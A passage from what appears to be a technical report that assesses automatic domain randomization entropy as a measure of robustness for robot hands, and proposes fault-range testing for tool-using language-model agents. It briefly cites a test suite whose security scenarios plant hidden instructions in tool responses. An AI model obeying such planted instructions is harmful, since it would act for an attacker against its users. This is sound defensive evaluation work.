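Some independent evidence suggests why width might help. In the earlier test, where a small network predicted the block's size from the policy's memory, Akkaya and colleagues found that accuracy rose with each wider range, from 68% for ADR (Small) to 75% for ADR (Medium), 79% for ADR (Large) and 83% for ADR (XL). Guessing would be right half the time.

These are mostly the same snapshots as before, so more training could explain the trend just as well as wider ranges. The test may also have been easier for the policies trained on wider ranges. If each policy's blocks came from its own training ranges, the blocks differed more in size for ADR (XL) than for ADR (Small), and larger differences are easier to detect.

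Cube masses varied more than fourfold in the Rubik's cube training, but the same small network could tell heavy cubes from light ones only 50 to 60% of the time. It could tell large cubes from small ones over 80% of the time. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that mass matters less for the task. If so, the policy could tolerate a wide range of masses without having learned much about them, and the range would still raise the entropy.

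Akkaya and colleagues also measured how a Rubik's cube policy adapted over 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4. When they erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the next flip took longer. When they disabled a random joint of the hand, failures rose sharply and then became rarer as the policy adjusted, though it never fully recovered. This is good evidence that the policy learns about its surroundings during a trial. But they did not run the same tests on a policy trained with narrow ranges, so memory and a moderate amount of randomization might have been enough.

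### NVIDIA's hand

Handa and colleagues repeated the comparison between ADR and hand-tuned ranges on their four-fingered hand. They tested each policy on three days, with ten trials a day, because a robot's behaviour changes with temperature, lighting and wear. They did not cap successes at 50. The ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes on the three days, and the hand-tuned policy averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0.

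Over all 30 trials, the ADR policy averaged 25.1 successes, about twice the hand-tuned policy's 12.2. Much of the difference came from a few very long runs, including one of 112 successes. The median was 17 for the ADR policy and 10 for the hand-tuned one. The ADR policy reached ten targets in 21 of its 30 trials, compared with 16 of 30 for the hand-tuned policy. The hand-tuned policy tended to get the cube stuck in positions that the ADR policy could get out of.

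So ADR also helped on a second robot, in a second simulator and for a second team. This is valuable because OpenAI's results come from a single robot. The usual doubt about training time remains, since the ADR policy trained for 60 hours and the hand-tuned one for 34. But the extra hours might not have mattered much, because training with hand-tuned ranges levelled off after about 32 hours.

However, this is a weak test of entropy because Handa and colleagues don't give an entropy for the hand-tuned policy. Their results compare two methods of choosing ranges but don't relate success to entropy. Comparing the two laboratories doesn't help either, because NVIDIA's best policies had slightly lower entropy than ADR (Medium), which achieved only 3.2 successes on OpenAI's hand.

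Handa and colleagues also noticed that policies trained on the same ranges from different random starting points could behave quite differently on the robot. They suspect that many policies behave alike in simulation and differ only on real hardware. They give no figures for this and say that they have not backed observations of this kind with rigorous experiments. If they are right, results from one policy per width, like those in OpenAI's tables, could easily be misleading.

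Their remark echoes *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2020), which proposes a different predictor. Researchers train a second model alongside the policy to predict what will happen next in the simulation, then check it against a fixed set of movements recorded on the real robot. The paper reports that the resulting score correlates highly with the policy's performance, both in simulation and on real robots. Unlike this score, width uses no information about real behaviour beyond the initial calibration, which may be why it misses changes such as new fingertips.

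### Wider is not always better

Recent work on other robots gives more reasons for caution. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared narrow, medium and wide ranges for a walking humanoid and measured how closely each policy kept to a commanded forward speed. The medium ranges gave the smallest typical error, 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.27 for the wide ranges and 0.35 for the narrow ones. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. According to the paper, very wide ranges teach a policy to move conservatively, which helps in unusual conditions but makes it less accurate in normal ones.

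*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same warning for tasks that need fast, precise motion. It recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. If p(s) is the chance of success at severity s, widening the ranges can raise p(s) far from normal conditions while lowering p(0). OpenAI's block results don't show this tradeoff, since the policy trained on the widest ranges was also the best. But those policies kept training for months, and the 50-target count doesn't measure precision beyond getting the block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target.

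Which properties vary can matter as much as how widely they vary. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested five kinds of variation for robots that follow instructions using camera images. Varying the camera position and the table height helped most on real robots, while varying the background or the lighting alone helped only modestly. Varying all five together worked best. ADR entropy doesn't reflect these differences because it averages over parameters, so doubling the lighting range raises it as much as doubling the camera range.

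The shape of the distribution matters too. In *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to choose the simulated conditions, rewarding it for both the policy's success and the variety of conditions. The network can favour some combinations of values and avoid others, which ADR can't do because it sets a separate range for each parameter. They report that the resulting policies were more robust than those trained with simpler learned distributions, in six simulated settings and one real one.

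### Success at a shared width

*EigenDEXplore* (Gupta, Lum and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a robot hand explores during training, uses ADR entropy in a way that avoids several of these problems. A learning policy tries random variations on its actions, usually varying each joint independently. Gupta and colleagues added variations in which several joints move together, using patterns extracted from videos of human hands. They reasoned that turning a cube takes coordinated finger movements, which independent variations rarely produce.

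Gupta and colleagues used ADR to train policies on NVIDIA's cube-turning task with the new method and the usual one, giving each method five random starting points and the same number of training steps. ADR widened the ranges by different amounts for different policies, so the team tested every policy in simulation at the same randomization level, −0.5 npd, which is a typical width of about 0.61. The new method averaged 12.3 successes and the usual one 8.8. Because the test ranges were equally wide for both methods, the difference came entirely from how well the policies performed within them.

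The researchers then tested one policy from each method on a real hand, with 40 trials per policy. The new method averaged 11.90 successes per trial and the usual one 8.45. The new method's advantage was about 40% in simulation and 41% on the robot, so for this one pair, the success count at a fixed width predicted the real difference almost exactly.

One pair can't establish a rule, and a match this close is probably partly luck. Training width may also have played a role. The new method moved through ADR's widening ranges earlier in training, so its policy may have had more varied practice by the time it reached the robot. But the design is better than most of the earlier ones. Five training runs per method guard against a lucky start in simulation, and 40 trials give a steadier average on the hand than ten. The design also separates how varied the conditions are from how often the policy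 succeeds in them, while ADR entropy combines the two.

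## What a mastered range guarantees and what it leaves out

ADR widens a range only after the policy has passed a test at one of the range's bounds. A range is mastered if the policy passes at both bounds. Mastery guarantees something about success in use, but only under assumptions that ADR doesn't check, and the guarantee is weak even when they hold.

### A lower bound on success in use

Take a single kind of difficulty with severity s. Suppose that p(s), the chance of success, never rises as s increases, and that it is at least t at the range's edge. Then p(s) is at least t everywhere inside the range. Episodes outside the range might all fail, so

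success in use ≥ t × (share of deployment episodes inside the range)

The argument also works for any average score that can't fall below zero, such as the share of 50 targets that a robot hand reaches. OpenAI's ranges widened when the hand averaged 20 targets out of 50, so t = 0.4. The guarantee is then 36% if 90% of deployment conditions lie inside the range, and 40% if all of them do. Widening the range can't raise the guarantee above 40%, but doubling t would double it at any width.

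The hypothetical booking agent from the background section completes 40% of bookings when faults are severe. A range that reaches the severe faults gives t = 0.4 and includes every episode at both airlines in that example, so the guarantee is a success rate of at least 40% at each. The agent's actual success rates are 94% and 82.5%. The guarantee is true, but it is far too low to be useful and doesn't distinguish the two airlines.

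A policy may perform well above ADR's lower bound, since most policies do much better in the middle of a range than at its edge. If the developer also published the 90% success rate with mild faults, the guarantee would rise to 89.5% at the first airline and 80% at the second.

The share of deployment episodes that fall inside the range is harder to determine. It depends on the operating conditions of the airline or the physical hand, which ADR's training records don't contain. Someone has to measure those conditions, and on a robot that means estimating quantities such as friction and tendon slack, which engineers randomize because they are hard to measure.

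### When the middle of a range is harder than its edge

The guarantee fails if p(s) can rise with severity. For a booking agent, this could easily happen with stale data. Yesterday's fare looks right, so the agent books at the wrong price, whereas a fare from 1995 looks absurd enough that the agent searches again. An agent tested only on the stalest fares in the range would pass, then fail on the mildly stale fares it meets every day.

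Curtis and colleagues built a toy problem in which an agent on a flat surface must report its own position from noisy readings that are clear only near certain points. When those points form a ring, the task is impossible in the middle of the surface and possible further out. If automatic domain randomization (ADR) started from the middle, it would never widen its first range, because the policy would never score well enough. Curtis and colleagues note that the task may also be impossible at the centre of some of their other test problems.

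ADR has some protection against such holes, because it draws all the other parameters at random whenever it tests a bound. Suppose a policy fails completely in the middle 60% of the friction range and reaches all 50 targets everywhere else. It passes easily at the friction bounds. At every other parameter's bounds, 60% of the episodes fall in the hole and score 0, and the rest score 50. The average is exactly 20, which is just enough to pass, so the policy passes every test even though it fails in most of its training worlds. With a larger hole, it would fail the tests at the other parameters' bounds. This is an extreme case, but a policy that averages 30 outside a hole could still pass if the hole covered a third of a range.

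Testing a policy inside its randomization ranges can reveal conditions where it fails, which publishing the ranges in more detail cannot do. This testing takes little compute in simulation. Curtis and colleagues measure coverage, the share of a fixed set of conditions in which the policy scores above a threshold. They estimate it from 4,096 conditions drawn evenly from the full ranges, which keeps the standard error below one percentage point.

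Tiboni and colleagues use a similar measure, the success rate over the full ranges, and they compared it with results on a real robot arm. The arm had to push a box to within 3 cm of a target without knowing where the box's centre of mass was. These are the success rates for five ways of choosing the training conditions:

| Training conditions | Success over the full ranges, simulation | Success on the real arm |
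|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 15.06% | 13.33% |
| Full ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| A method that fits a bell curve to the full ranges | 37.77% | 46.67% |
| ADR | 30.45% | 26.67% |
| Tiboni and colleagues' method | 66.57% | 60% |

The order is the same in both columns. The policies trained on the full ranges from the start had the highest possible entropy but learned nothing. With only 30 real trials per method, the real success rates could easily be off by 9 percentage points, but success over a fixed range was clearly more informative here than the width of the training ranges.

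### What 20 successes out of 50 means

OpenAI's threshold of 20 may sound low or high depending on the job. Assume that the hand has the same chance q of reaching every target, whatever happened before, and that an episode ends at the first failure or after 50 successes. The chance of reaching at least k targets is then q^k, and the average number of successes is the sum of these chances:

q + q² + q³ + … + q⁵⁰ = 20

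The solution is q ≈ 0.958. The next table gives the chances of longer runs at this threshold and at the lower one, where ADR narrows a range.

| Average successes at the bound | One target | Ten targets in a row | All 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (ADR widens the range) | 95.8% | 65% | 11.5% |
| 10 (ADR narrows the range) | 91.0% | 39% | 0.9% |

A policy that has just mastered a range is good at single turns of the block but poor at long sequences of them. Any figure in the first row could serve as t in the guarantee, depending on what counts as success. For a job of 50 turns, a mastered range that covers every deployment condition guarantees a success rate of only about 11.5%.

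The assumption of equal, independent chances is only approximate. In the adaptation tests described earlier, Akkaya and colleagues also found that the policy was much more likely to fail during the first few flips. If failures cluster early, more episodes end almost immediately, and more of the rest run to the end. The block policy ADR (Medium) may show this pattern. It averaged 34.4 successes in simulation. With equal chances, that average would mean 46% of trials reach all 50 targets, but the median was 50, so at least half did.

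Without the assumption, we can infer very little about complete runs from an average of 20. The share of episodes that reach 50 targets could be anywhere from zero, if every episode stops at 20, to 40%, if all the others fail at the first target.

The same threshold can also require different levels of skill. Handa and colleagues and OpenAI both required 20 successes, but in training Handa and colleagues counted a success only when the cube was within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of its target, while OpenAI allowed 0.4 radians. For OpenAI's vision networks, ADR instead widened a range when at least 70% of images met every accuracy target, such as 5 degrees for orientation and 5 mm for position.

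Developers could easily fix these problems by reporting more. ADR already records the success count of every episode at a bound, so they could publish the distribution of those counts and their definition of a success.

### Where a bound comes to rest

The width a frozen policy tolerates depends on where the search starts, and the size of this effect depends on how steeply performance falls from an average of 20 to an average of 10.

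Suppose a policy averages 30 successes at the calibrated value of a parameter, and the average falls linearly to 20 at a distance of 0.5 and 10 at a distance of 1, in both directions. Starting from zero width, ADR moves the bounds out to ±0.52 and stops. Starting from a very wide range, it moves them in to ±0.98 and stops. The same policy therefore gets a width of 1.04 or 1.96. If every parameter behaved this way, the two entropies would differ by 0.63 npd, which is almost as large as the difference between OpenAI's hand-tuned block policy and ADR (XL). With NVIDIA's lower threshold of 5, starting from the very wide range would leave the bounds near ±1.25.

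The effect may be smaller in practice. If every range starts wide, every test is harder, which pulls the bounds further in. The effect would also nearly vanish for a policy whose performance fell sharply over a short distance, say from 20 successes at 0.50 to 10 at 0.54.

Chance also pushes the bounds outwards. With the equal chances assumed above, an average over 240 episodes has a standard error of about 1 success. At a bound where the policy's true average is 19, about one batch in six will average 20 or more by luck, and ADR will then move the bound out. ADR won't move it back until a batch averages 10 or less, so over many batches the bounds of a frozen policy can creep past the point where its true average is 20. Akkaya and colleagues ran ADR on their hand-tuned policies until the ranges stopped changing, which gave the bounds time to creep.

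The gap between the thresholds is useful in training because, with only one threshold, the bounds would move back and forth with every lucky or unlucky batch. To account for the gap when measuring robustness, researchers can run the search from both a narrow and a wide start and report both widths, along with the average score at each final bound.

### Several extremes at once

The guarantee applies when severity is a single number. With many parameters, passing at a bound shows only that the policy does well enough on average when one parameter is extreme and the others vary at random. If moving away from the calibrated values never improves performance, the policy must also average at least t over the whole box of ranges. But it can still fail in the corners of the box, where several parameters are extreme together. With ten parameters, ADR tests all 20 bounds, but the box has 1,024 corners.

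Random draws seldom come near the corners. Suppose the task is hardest in one tenth of the range of each of ten independent parameters. Three or more parameters fall in their hardest tenths in only about 7% of episodes. This rises to about 23% in tests at the bounds, where one parameter is already extreme and only two or more of the other nine have to join it. A policy could score 0 in all of those episodes and still pass if it averaged 26 in the rest.

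One reply is that real conditions may seldom reach the corners of the range either. If they vary independently and tend to stay closer to the calibrated values than the training draws do, the guarantee about average performance carries over to deployment. Another reply is that joint extremes become common in training as researchers add parameters. With 30 independent parameters, three or more fall in the worst tenth of their ranges in about 59% of episodes, so the policy gets plenty of practice with several bad values at once.

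Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on the parameters varying independently. If they do, any particular three are in their worst tenths together in only one episode in 1,000. On a real hand, wear could loosen the tendons, slow the joints and smooth the fingertips at the same time. A combination that was rare in training would then be present in every episode until somebody repaired the hand.

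ADR doesn't model the joint distribution of the parameters, or how performance on one parameter depends on another. Handa and colleagues attribute the effect of widening order, described earlier, to this weakness. For the same reason, ADR may miss the best tradeoffs, and it can greatly improve the policy's handling of one parameter at the expense of another.

Keeping separate ranges on each of the eight processors is only a partial remedy. The policy sees more kinds of extremes than it would with a single set of ranges, but each processor still tests one bound at a time, and nothing directs it towards the combinations that matter. The processors might also widen their ranges in a similar order, since they all train the same policy.

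Learned joint distributions, like the one that Curtis and colleagues use, represent combinations of parameter values directly. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a heating and cooling controller on simulated rooms with 25 varying parameters. Its training can favour rooms with certain combinations of two properties, such as how much sunlight a room takes in and how much heat its contents store. This changes which rooms the policy trains on, but doesn't by itself show how well the policy handles any given combination.

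Separate ranges for each parameter don't show which combinations of values an agent can handle, so researchers need more tests. Tiboni and colleagues mapped two parameters for a simulated running robot by varying them over a grid, keeping the others at their normal values, and marking the cells where the robot succeeded. Such maps are easy to read, but ten parameters would need 45 of them to cover every pair, and there are also 120 groups of three. Random sampling avoids listing combinations but can miss rare ones. Of 4,096 random conditions, only about four would put three given parameters in the worst tenth of their ranges at the same time. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, using what they know about how the machine wears out or breaks.

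### Effects that no parameter represents

ADR can only widen ranges that somebody has written into the simulator. Akkaya and colleagues note that there may be effects on the real robot that the simulator leaves out, and that ADR "cannot randomize them". To address this, they added disturbances that don't correspond to any known effect, using what they call random network adversaries.

At the start of an episode, the software creates a small neural network with random weights and keeps it unchanged until the episode ends. The network receives the positions of the fingertips and the position, orientation and face angles of the cube, and outputs an action for every joint. The simulated hand then carries out a blend of the two actions:

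action = (1 − α) × policy's action + α × random network's action

At α = 0 the random network has no effect, and at α = 1 it controls the hand completely. The software also pushes and twists the cube, and a second number, β, sets how strongly. ADR widens the ranges of α and β like any others. The disturbance depends on what the hand and cube are doing, so it resembles a consistent fault more than ordinary random noise does. For instance, one finger might always pull left when the cube tilts.

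Akkaya and colleagues also tried purely random disturbances and networks trained to make the policy fail. The untrained networks produced the policies that did best in other simulated conditions. The researchers suggest that variety helped more than a strong opponent. They report this comparison only for simulation, so it doesn't show how much the untrained networks helped on the real hand.

Handa and colleagues also adopted the method, and their range for α grew from zero to 0.16. In the hardest episodes, the random network supplied about a sixth of each action. This is useful practice, but nobody knows what value of α corresponds to a worn fingertip or a burnt cable. Random networks are also unlikely to reproduce any particular fault exactly, and disturbing the joints and the cube doesn't imitate a camera that loses sight of the cube.

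On NVIDIA's hand, the policies trained with ADR tended to close their fingers around the cube, which hid its lettered faces from all three cameras and made the estimates of its position unreliable. The policy's own behaviour produced this condition, so engineers could hardly have chosen a range for it before training. Handa and colleagues noticed that the estimates sometimes jumped when the fingers blocked the view, so they occasionally fed the policy completely random cube positions during training, a fix that works only once someone has seen the problem.

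The strongest counterargument is that these policies often worked under conditions absent from their training. Besides poking the cube, OpenAI's testers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and covered it with a blanket. The policy still completed several moves in each case. NVIDIA's team ran most of its trials on a hand with a loose wire in the thumb, and its policies still achieved long runs of consecutive successes. So broad training probably helps with some effects outside the simulator. But OpenAI gave no success rates for its disturbances, and NVIDIA did not compare its results with trials on an undamaged thumb, so neither result shows how far the benefit extends.

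Better reporting can't fix this problem. Developers can list what they randomized, and readers can check the list for gaps, but both will miss a factor that nobody has thought of. The only remedy is to test the agent where it will be used and to keep monitoring it there.

### What the average hides

ADR entropy is an average, so it can stay high even when one important range is narrow. In the box-pushing task, for example, Tiboni and colleagues varied 17 parameters: 14 for the friction and damping of the arm's joints, and one each for the box's mass, the surface friction and the centre of mass. They designed the task around the centre of mass, but it would count for only one seventeenth of an ADR entropy. A policy could lose nine tenths of its centre-of-mass range and keep the same entropy if its joint ranges were each 18% wider, but it would be able to push only evenly loaded boxes.

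Adding parameters distorts the average too. A new parameter raises the entropy whenever the logarithm of its width is above the current average, so a few irrelevant parameters, such as the colour of the laboratory walls, could lift a policy past a better one. A new parameter can also lower the entropy of a policy that has become more robust. Suppose a policy has an entropy of −0.2 npd over 20 parameters, and then also masters NVIDIA's range for α, whose width of 0.16 has a logarithm of −1.83. Its entropy falls to about −0.28 npd, although it can now handle random interference in addition to everything it handled before. Developers who wanted a high score would have a reason to leave out the harder test.

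An average across parameters is useful for following a single training run, because 30 separate ranges are hard to take in together and the average tracks progress well when most of them widen together. Listing the ranges is better for judging a finished policy. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), a study of robot grasping, lists the starting value, step size and final range of each parameter that ADR varied, and plots how the bounds moved during training. Table friction, for example, started at 0.3 and ended with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. An engineer whose table has a friction of 0.7 can see that the policy never trained on a table with that much friction.

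## Measuring fault ranges for agents that use software tools

An engineer could use a list of ranges for a booking agent too. It might show that the agent still completes most bookings when the flight search fails on up to 20% of calls, or responds up to 8 seconds late. ADR's boundary tests could produce such a list for an agent that has finished training, but only for faults with a scale of severity.

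### Faults with a natural range

Three properties of a failing tool work much like friction or mass in a simulator:

| Parameter | Possible units | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Share of calls | 1 |
| Delay | Seconds | The agent's timeout |
| Length of an outage | Consecutive calls, or seconds | The length of an episode |

The lower bound of each range stays at zero, where the tool works normally, so the width equals the upper bound.

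As with the robot hand, the entropy depends on the choice of units. It also depends on the upper limit of the delay range, which should be the timeout because all longer delays have the same effect. If the agent's software abandons a call after 10 seconds, an agent that can handle a 20-second delay can also handle a 200-second one, and ADR would keep widening the range forever.

Whether an outage's length is set in calls or in seconds changes what the test measures. A three-call outage ends after the agent has tried three times, which may take less than a second, whereas a 30-second outage outlasts a burst of quick retries.

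A fault range should specify outage length as well as failure probability, because the same failure rate can come in very different patterns. If each call fails independently 20% of the time, 89% of ten-call tasks have at least one failure, but retrying the call usually works. If the service instead goes down for hours at a time, for a total of a fifth of the day, only about a fifth of short tasks are affected, but retrying doesn't help them. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* controls this pattern directly with software that breaks the first call to a chosen tool, then applies a set rule for whether later calls fail too.

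### Kinds of fault without an order

Stale data, a changed schema and a wrong answer are different kinds of fault that don't fit on a single scale. A schema is the format of a tool's inputs and outputs, and it changes when, for example, the airline renames the field for the departure date. ADR works by testing the edge of a range, which a list of fault types doesn't have. Stale copies can be ordered by age, but the oldest can be the easiest to notice, like the fare from 1995.

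Entropy has a separate definition for unordered kinds. If q is the share of injected faults that belong to a given kind, then

entropy = −Σ q log q

where the sum runs over the kinds. Three equally common kinds give log 3, or about 1.10 nats, and a single kind gives 0. But this number describes the tester's mix of faults, so it is the same for every agent that takes the test. It also depends on how finely the tester divides the faults. AgentCheck, the test suite by Mazumder and Lia, has 12 types of fault, which would give 2.48 nats in equal shares. Splitting server errors into codes 500, 502 and 503 would make 14 types and 2.64 nats, though the agent would face much the same faults.

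A more workable approach is to give each kind of fault its own frequency, such as the chance that a stale copy replaces the fresh result of a call. ADR can then widen the frequency's range as usual. However, when faults are rare, many tasks contain none. For example, an agent that never notices stale data might fail whenever it receives any and succeed otherwise. On tasks with five calls, it would still complete half of them at a fault frequency of 0.13. With a 50% threshold, its measured width would therefore be 0.13, even though it has no skill at handling the fault. Testers should also report the success rate among episodes in which the fault occurred.

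Mazumder and Lia inject exactly one fault into every test. Their 120 scenarios form three groups of 40: execution faults such as timeouts, data-quality faults such as stale or empty results, and security faults such as hidden instructions in a tool's response. To pass a data-quality scenario, an agent has to flag the defect. The best of their five agents, built on a DeepSeek model, passed 76 of the 80 execution and security scenarios but only 29 of the 40 data-quality ones. The weakest, built on a Llama model, passed 64 of the 80 and 13 of the 40.

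Mazumder and Lia created the data-quality scenarios themselves, and they call the pattern a hypothesis. Kraishan used different tasks and similarly found that results depended more on a fault's visibility than on its name. An average over all kinds of fault would hide this weakness.

### A protocol for a finished agent

The protocol below was put together for this report from ADR's rules and practices in fault-injection testing. None of the studies of tool-using agents discussed here reports running ADR on a finished agent. The precedent is OpenAI's measurement of how wide a randomization range its hand-tuned robot policies tolerated.

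1. Choose the tasks and define success. Some faults make a task impossible, such as a permanent outage of the only booking tool. The tester has to decide beforehand whether an honest report of the problem then counts as a success.
2. Choose the ordered parameters, their units and their limits. Give each unordered kind of fault its own frequency.
3. Freeze the whole agent: the model version, its instructions, the timeouts and any code that repeats failed calls. Restore the database before each episode.
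4. Set the thresholds, for example widening a range at 50% success and narrowing it at 40%. Claude Opus 4.1, which completed 54% of the airline tasks with its tools working, would get a width of zero at a threshold of 60%, so the threshold must suit the weakest agent in the comparison.
5. Set one parameter to its bound, draw the others at random, run 240 episodes, and move the bound by 0.02 if the success rate calls for it. Repeat until the bounds settle, starting once from no faults and once from the upper limits.
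6. Report every bound, the success rate there, and the number of faults that the agent actually met.

The database needs particular care. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which describes training a language model on simulated tools, warns that inconsistent databases can make correct solutions count as failures. An injected fault can have the same effect if it leaves the simulated airline in a state that no agent could repair.

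For each wrong answer, the evaluation should also record whether later tool calls exposed the error. *SSCBench* explains that two runs can share the same fault and the same outcome even though later calls exposed the error in only one of them. An agent that books at a false price after seeing the true one has made a worse mistake than an agent that had no way to check.

### What the protocol would cost

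At 240 episodes for each step of 0.02, raising the bound for failure probability from 0 to 0.6 takes 7,200 episodes, even if the agent passes every test. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), 1,350 runs of agents on locally hosted models took about 58 hours. At that pace, 7,200 episodes would take about 13 days. Twelve kinds of fault, each with its own frequency range up to 0.6, would need 86,400 episodes.

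A large laboratory could do this. The LongCat report describes training with up to 32,000 simulated environments. A small company testing a booking agent probably couldn't, but it doesn't need such small steps. Small steps give an agent time to adapt during training, and a finished agent doesn't adapt. A tester can try a failure probability of 0.3 first, then 0.15 or 0.45 depending on the result, and keep halving the interval. About five tests, or 1,200 episodes, locate the bound to within 0.02.

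This shortcut assumes that success falls steadily as faults become more frequent and that the other ranges stay fixed. With 240 episodes and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so chance may decide the last step or two. The true uncertainty is larger if the tester has only 50 different tasks and runs each about five times, because the agent may do better or worse on tasks outside the set.

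### When the width measures the surrounding software

A language model calls tools through the developer's code, which can retry a failed call without reporting the error to the model. Suppose each attempt fails independently with probability 0.6 and the code allows three retries. All four attempts fail with probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so the model receives an error on about 13% of its calls. If a task needs ten calls and fails when any of them does, it succeeds about 25% of the time with retries and about 0.01% of the time without them.

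Retries greatly widen the range. At a 50% threshold, this ten-call agent tolerates a failure probability of about 0.07 without retries and 0.51 with them. The logarithm of the width rises by 2.0 nats, although the language model is the same. The airline benefits from the wider range because it uses the whole system. The range is misleading when a buyer attributes it to the model alone and then connects that model to different software.

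Retries help with only some faults. When Mazumder and Lia added them to their weakest agent and reran the same scenarios, success on timeouts and similar errors rose from as low as 30% to 100%. On stale data, the agent still succeeded only 3 or 4 times in 10 whatever fix they tried, presumably because retry code runs only after an error, and stale data don't produce one. Empty results don't produce an error either, but success on them rose from 1 in 10 to 7 in 10 when all the fixes ran together, so software can catch some faults of this kind.

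However, the 100% overstates robustness. AgentCheck breaks one chosen call, so a retry always reaches a working tool. An agent with the same code could fail every time during a long outage, and its range width for outage length would show that.

Choosing the right response to each fault can matter as much as the number of attempts. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) compared several kinds of control software on 100 tasks with identical faults. Their version, which diagnoses each failure before acting, for instance by repairing a badly formed request or fetching fresh data, completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for software that only retried. The gap was wider when the software had a single recovery attempt, with completion rates of 94.0% and 85.3%. A live language model was used only in a smaller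 second test, so these differences come from the control software.

Retries can also do harm when a call changes something. If the airline takes a payment but the confirmation is lost, a second attempt may charge the customer twice. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) studies this problem by testing the software that carries out an agent's actions. An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Xu recorded 96 model responses in advance and replayed them under ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just after a ticket update, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

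The full version of Xu's software gave every action a permanent identifier, kept a record of unfinished actions and checked the target system after a crash. In 200 pairs of trials with a crash or a repeated request, it never applied an action twice, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. With the check of the target system switched off, the software still made no duplicates, but after each of 100 crashes it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. The full version ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest one.

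Since the model responses were identical throughout, all of these differences came from the software. They also affect how testers should define success in the protocol's first step. Comparing the final database with the correct outcome would catch a double charge that a judge who reads only the agent's closing message would miss.

### Realistic faults and larger models

Iannillo and colleagues tested whether larger models cope better with tool faults. Their software, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. It can return errors, delay or drop responses, and alter results. To choose a realistic mix of faults, the team classified 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public software projects and matched the proportions of faults reported there.

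The experiment combined two models (gpt-oss-20B and the six times larger gpt-oss-120B), three software frameworks for running agents, and 25 tasks with three repetitions each. Every combination ran under three conditions: without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model scored each completed run out of 10, and runs that didn't finish scored 0.

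The average score for task completion fell from 8.08 with the injector idle to 3.23 with faults injected. The drop was 57% among runs that finished in both conditions, nearly the same as the overall 60%, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than crashes.

The larger model did not keep a greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, but that difference could be chance. It had also finished slightly fewer runs without faults, though the two models were close enough there to make this a fair test of size. The test covered only two models from one family, and given the statistical uncertainty, either could have a modest advantage.

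Most of the faults were permanent, which limits what the drop in score shows. In the team's mix, 91.3% of faults made the tool fail on every later call, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were brief or intermittent. A tool that always returns an error can't provide live data, so some of the drop was probably unavoidable. The experiment provides almost no evidence about brief failures, where retrying and waiting would help most.

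A fault range can easily be misleading if an agent doesn't encounter the faults. Some agents avoided them by not using the tools. In one run, an agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. ADR would give an agent that ignores its tools the widest possible range. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, and leaving these runs out raises the drop from 60% to 67%.

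Agents that make many calls have the opposite problem. Under the same settings, one framework met an average of 8.6 faults per run, while the other two met 2.3 and 1.8. The first framework also lost more of its score than the one that lost least, but Iannillo and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of worse error handling from the effect of meeting more faults. The same problem would affect any range of failure probability per call, which is why the protocol includes reporting the number of faults met.

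### Training on some faults and testing on others

A wide fault range would be worth more if practice with known faults prepared agents for unknown ones. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it by reinforcement learning on requests with 16 kinds of disturbance, including typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but no failing tools. In the test, the first tool call always returned an error, such as a timeout or a refused login, and the model passed if it then made the correct call. The middle column below follows from the other two:

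| Training | Accuracy, tools working | Accuracy after a tool error | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Undisturbed requests | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Disturbed requests | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize that training on disturbances closed about 27% of the gap left by ordinary training. But the original model's drop was already about as small as that of the model trained on disturbances. Ordinary training had made the model more fragile, and the disturbances mostly prevented that. After an error, the model trained on disturbances is still about 4 points better than the original, a modest gain.

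The gain seems to come from retrying more often. After an error, the newly trained model stopped without making another call in about 240 cases, compared with 380 for the model with ordinary training, but it made about 30 more wrong calls. Retrying helps in a test where the second call always reaches a working tool, but it might achieve little in a permanent outage.

A second comparison measures transfer between kinds of disturbance more directly. Training on typing errors and extra tools raised accuracy on misleading tool descriptions from 18.8% to 23.0%. When a training set of the same size also included misleading descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training without misleading descriptions therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement that training with them did.

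Zhou and colleagues used a fixed mix of disturbances, so no range widened as their agent improved. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to ADR. The agent attempts each task many times, sometimes under normal conditions and sometimes with unclear users or tool results that are missing, truncated, wrong or padded. When its success rate with this noise comes within 5 percentage points of its rate under normal conditions, the training software makes the noise more frequent or more severe.

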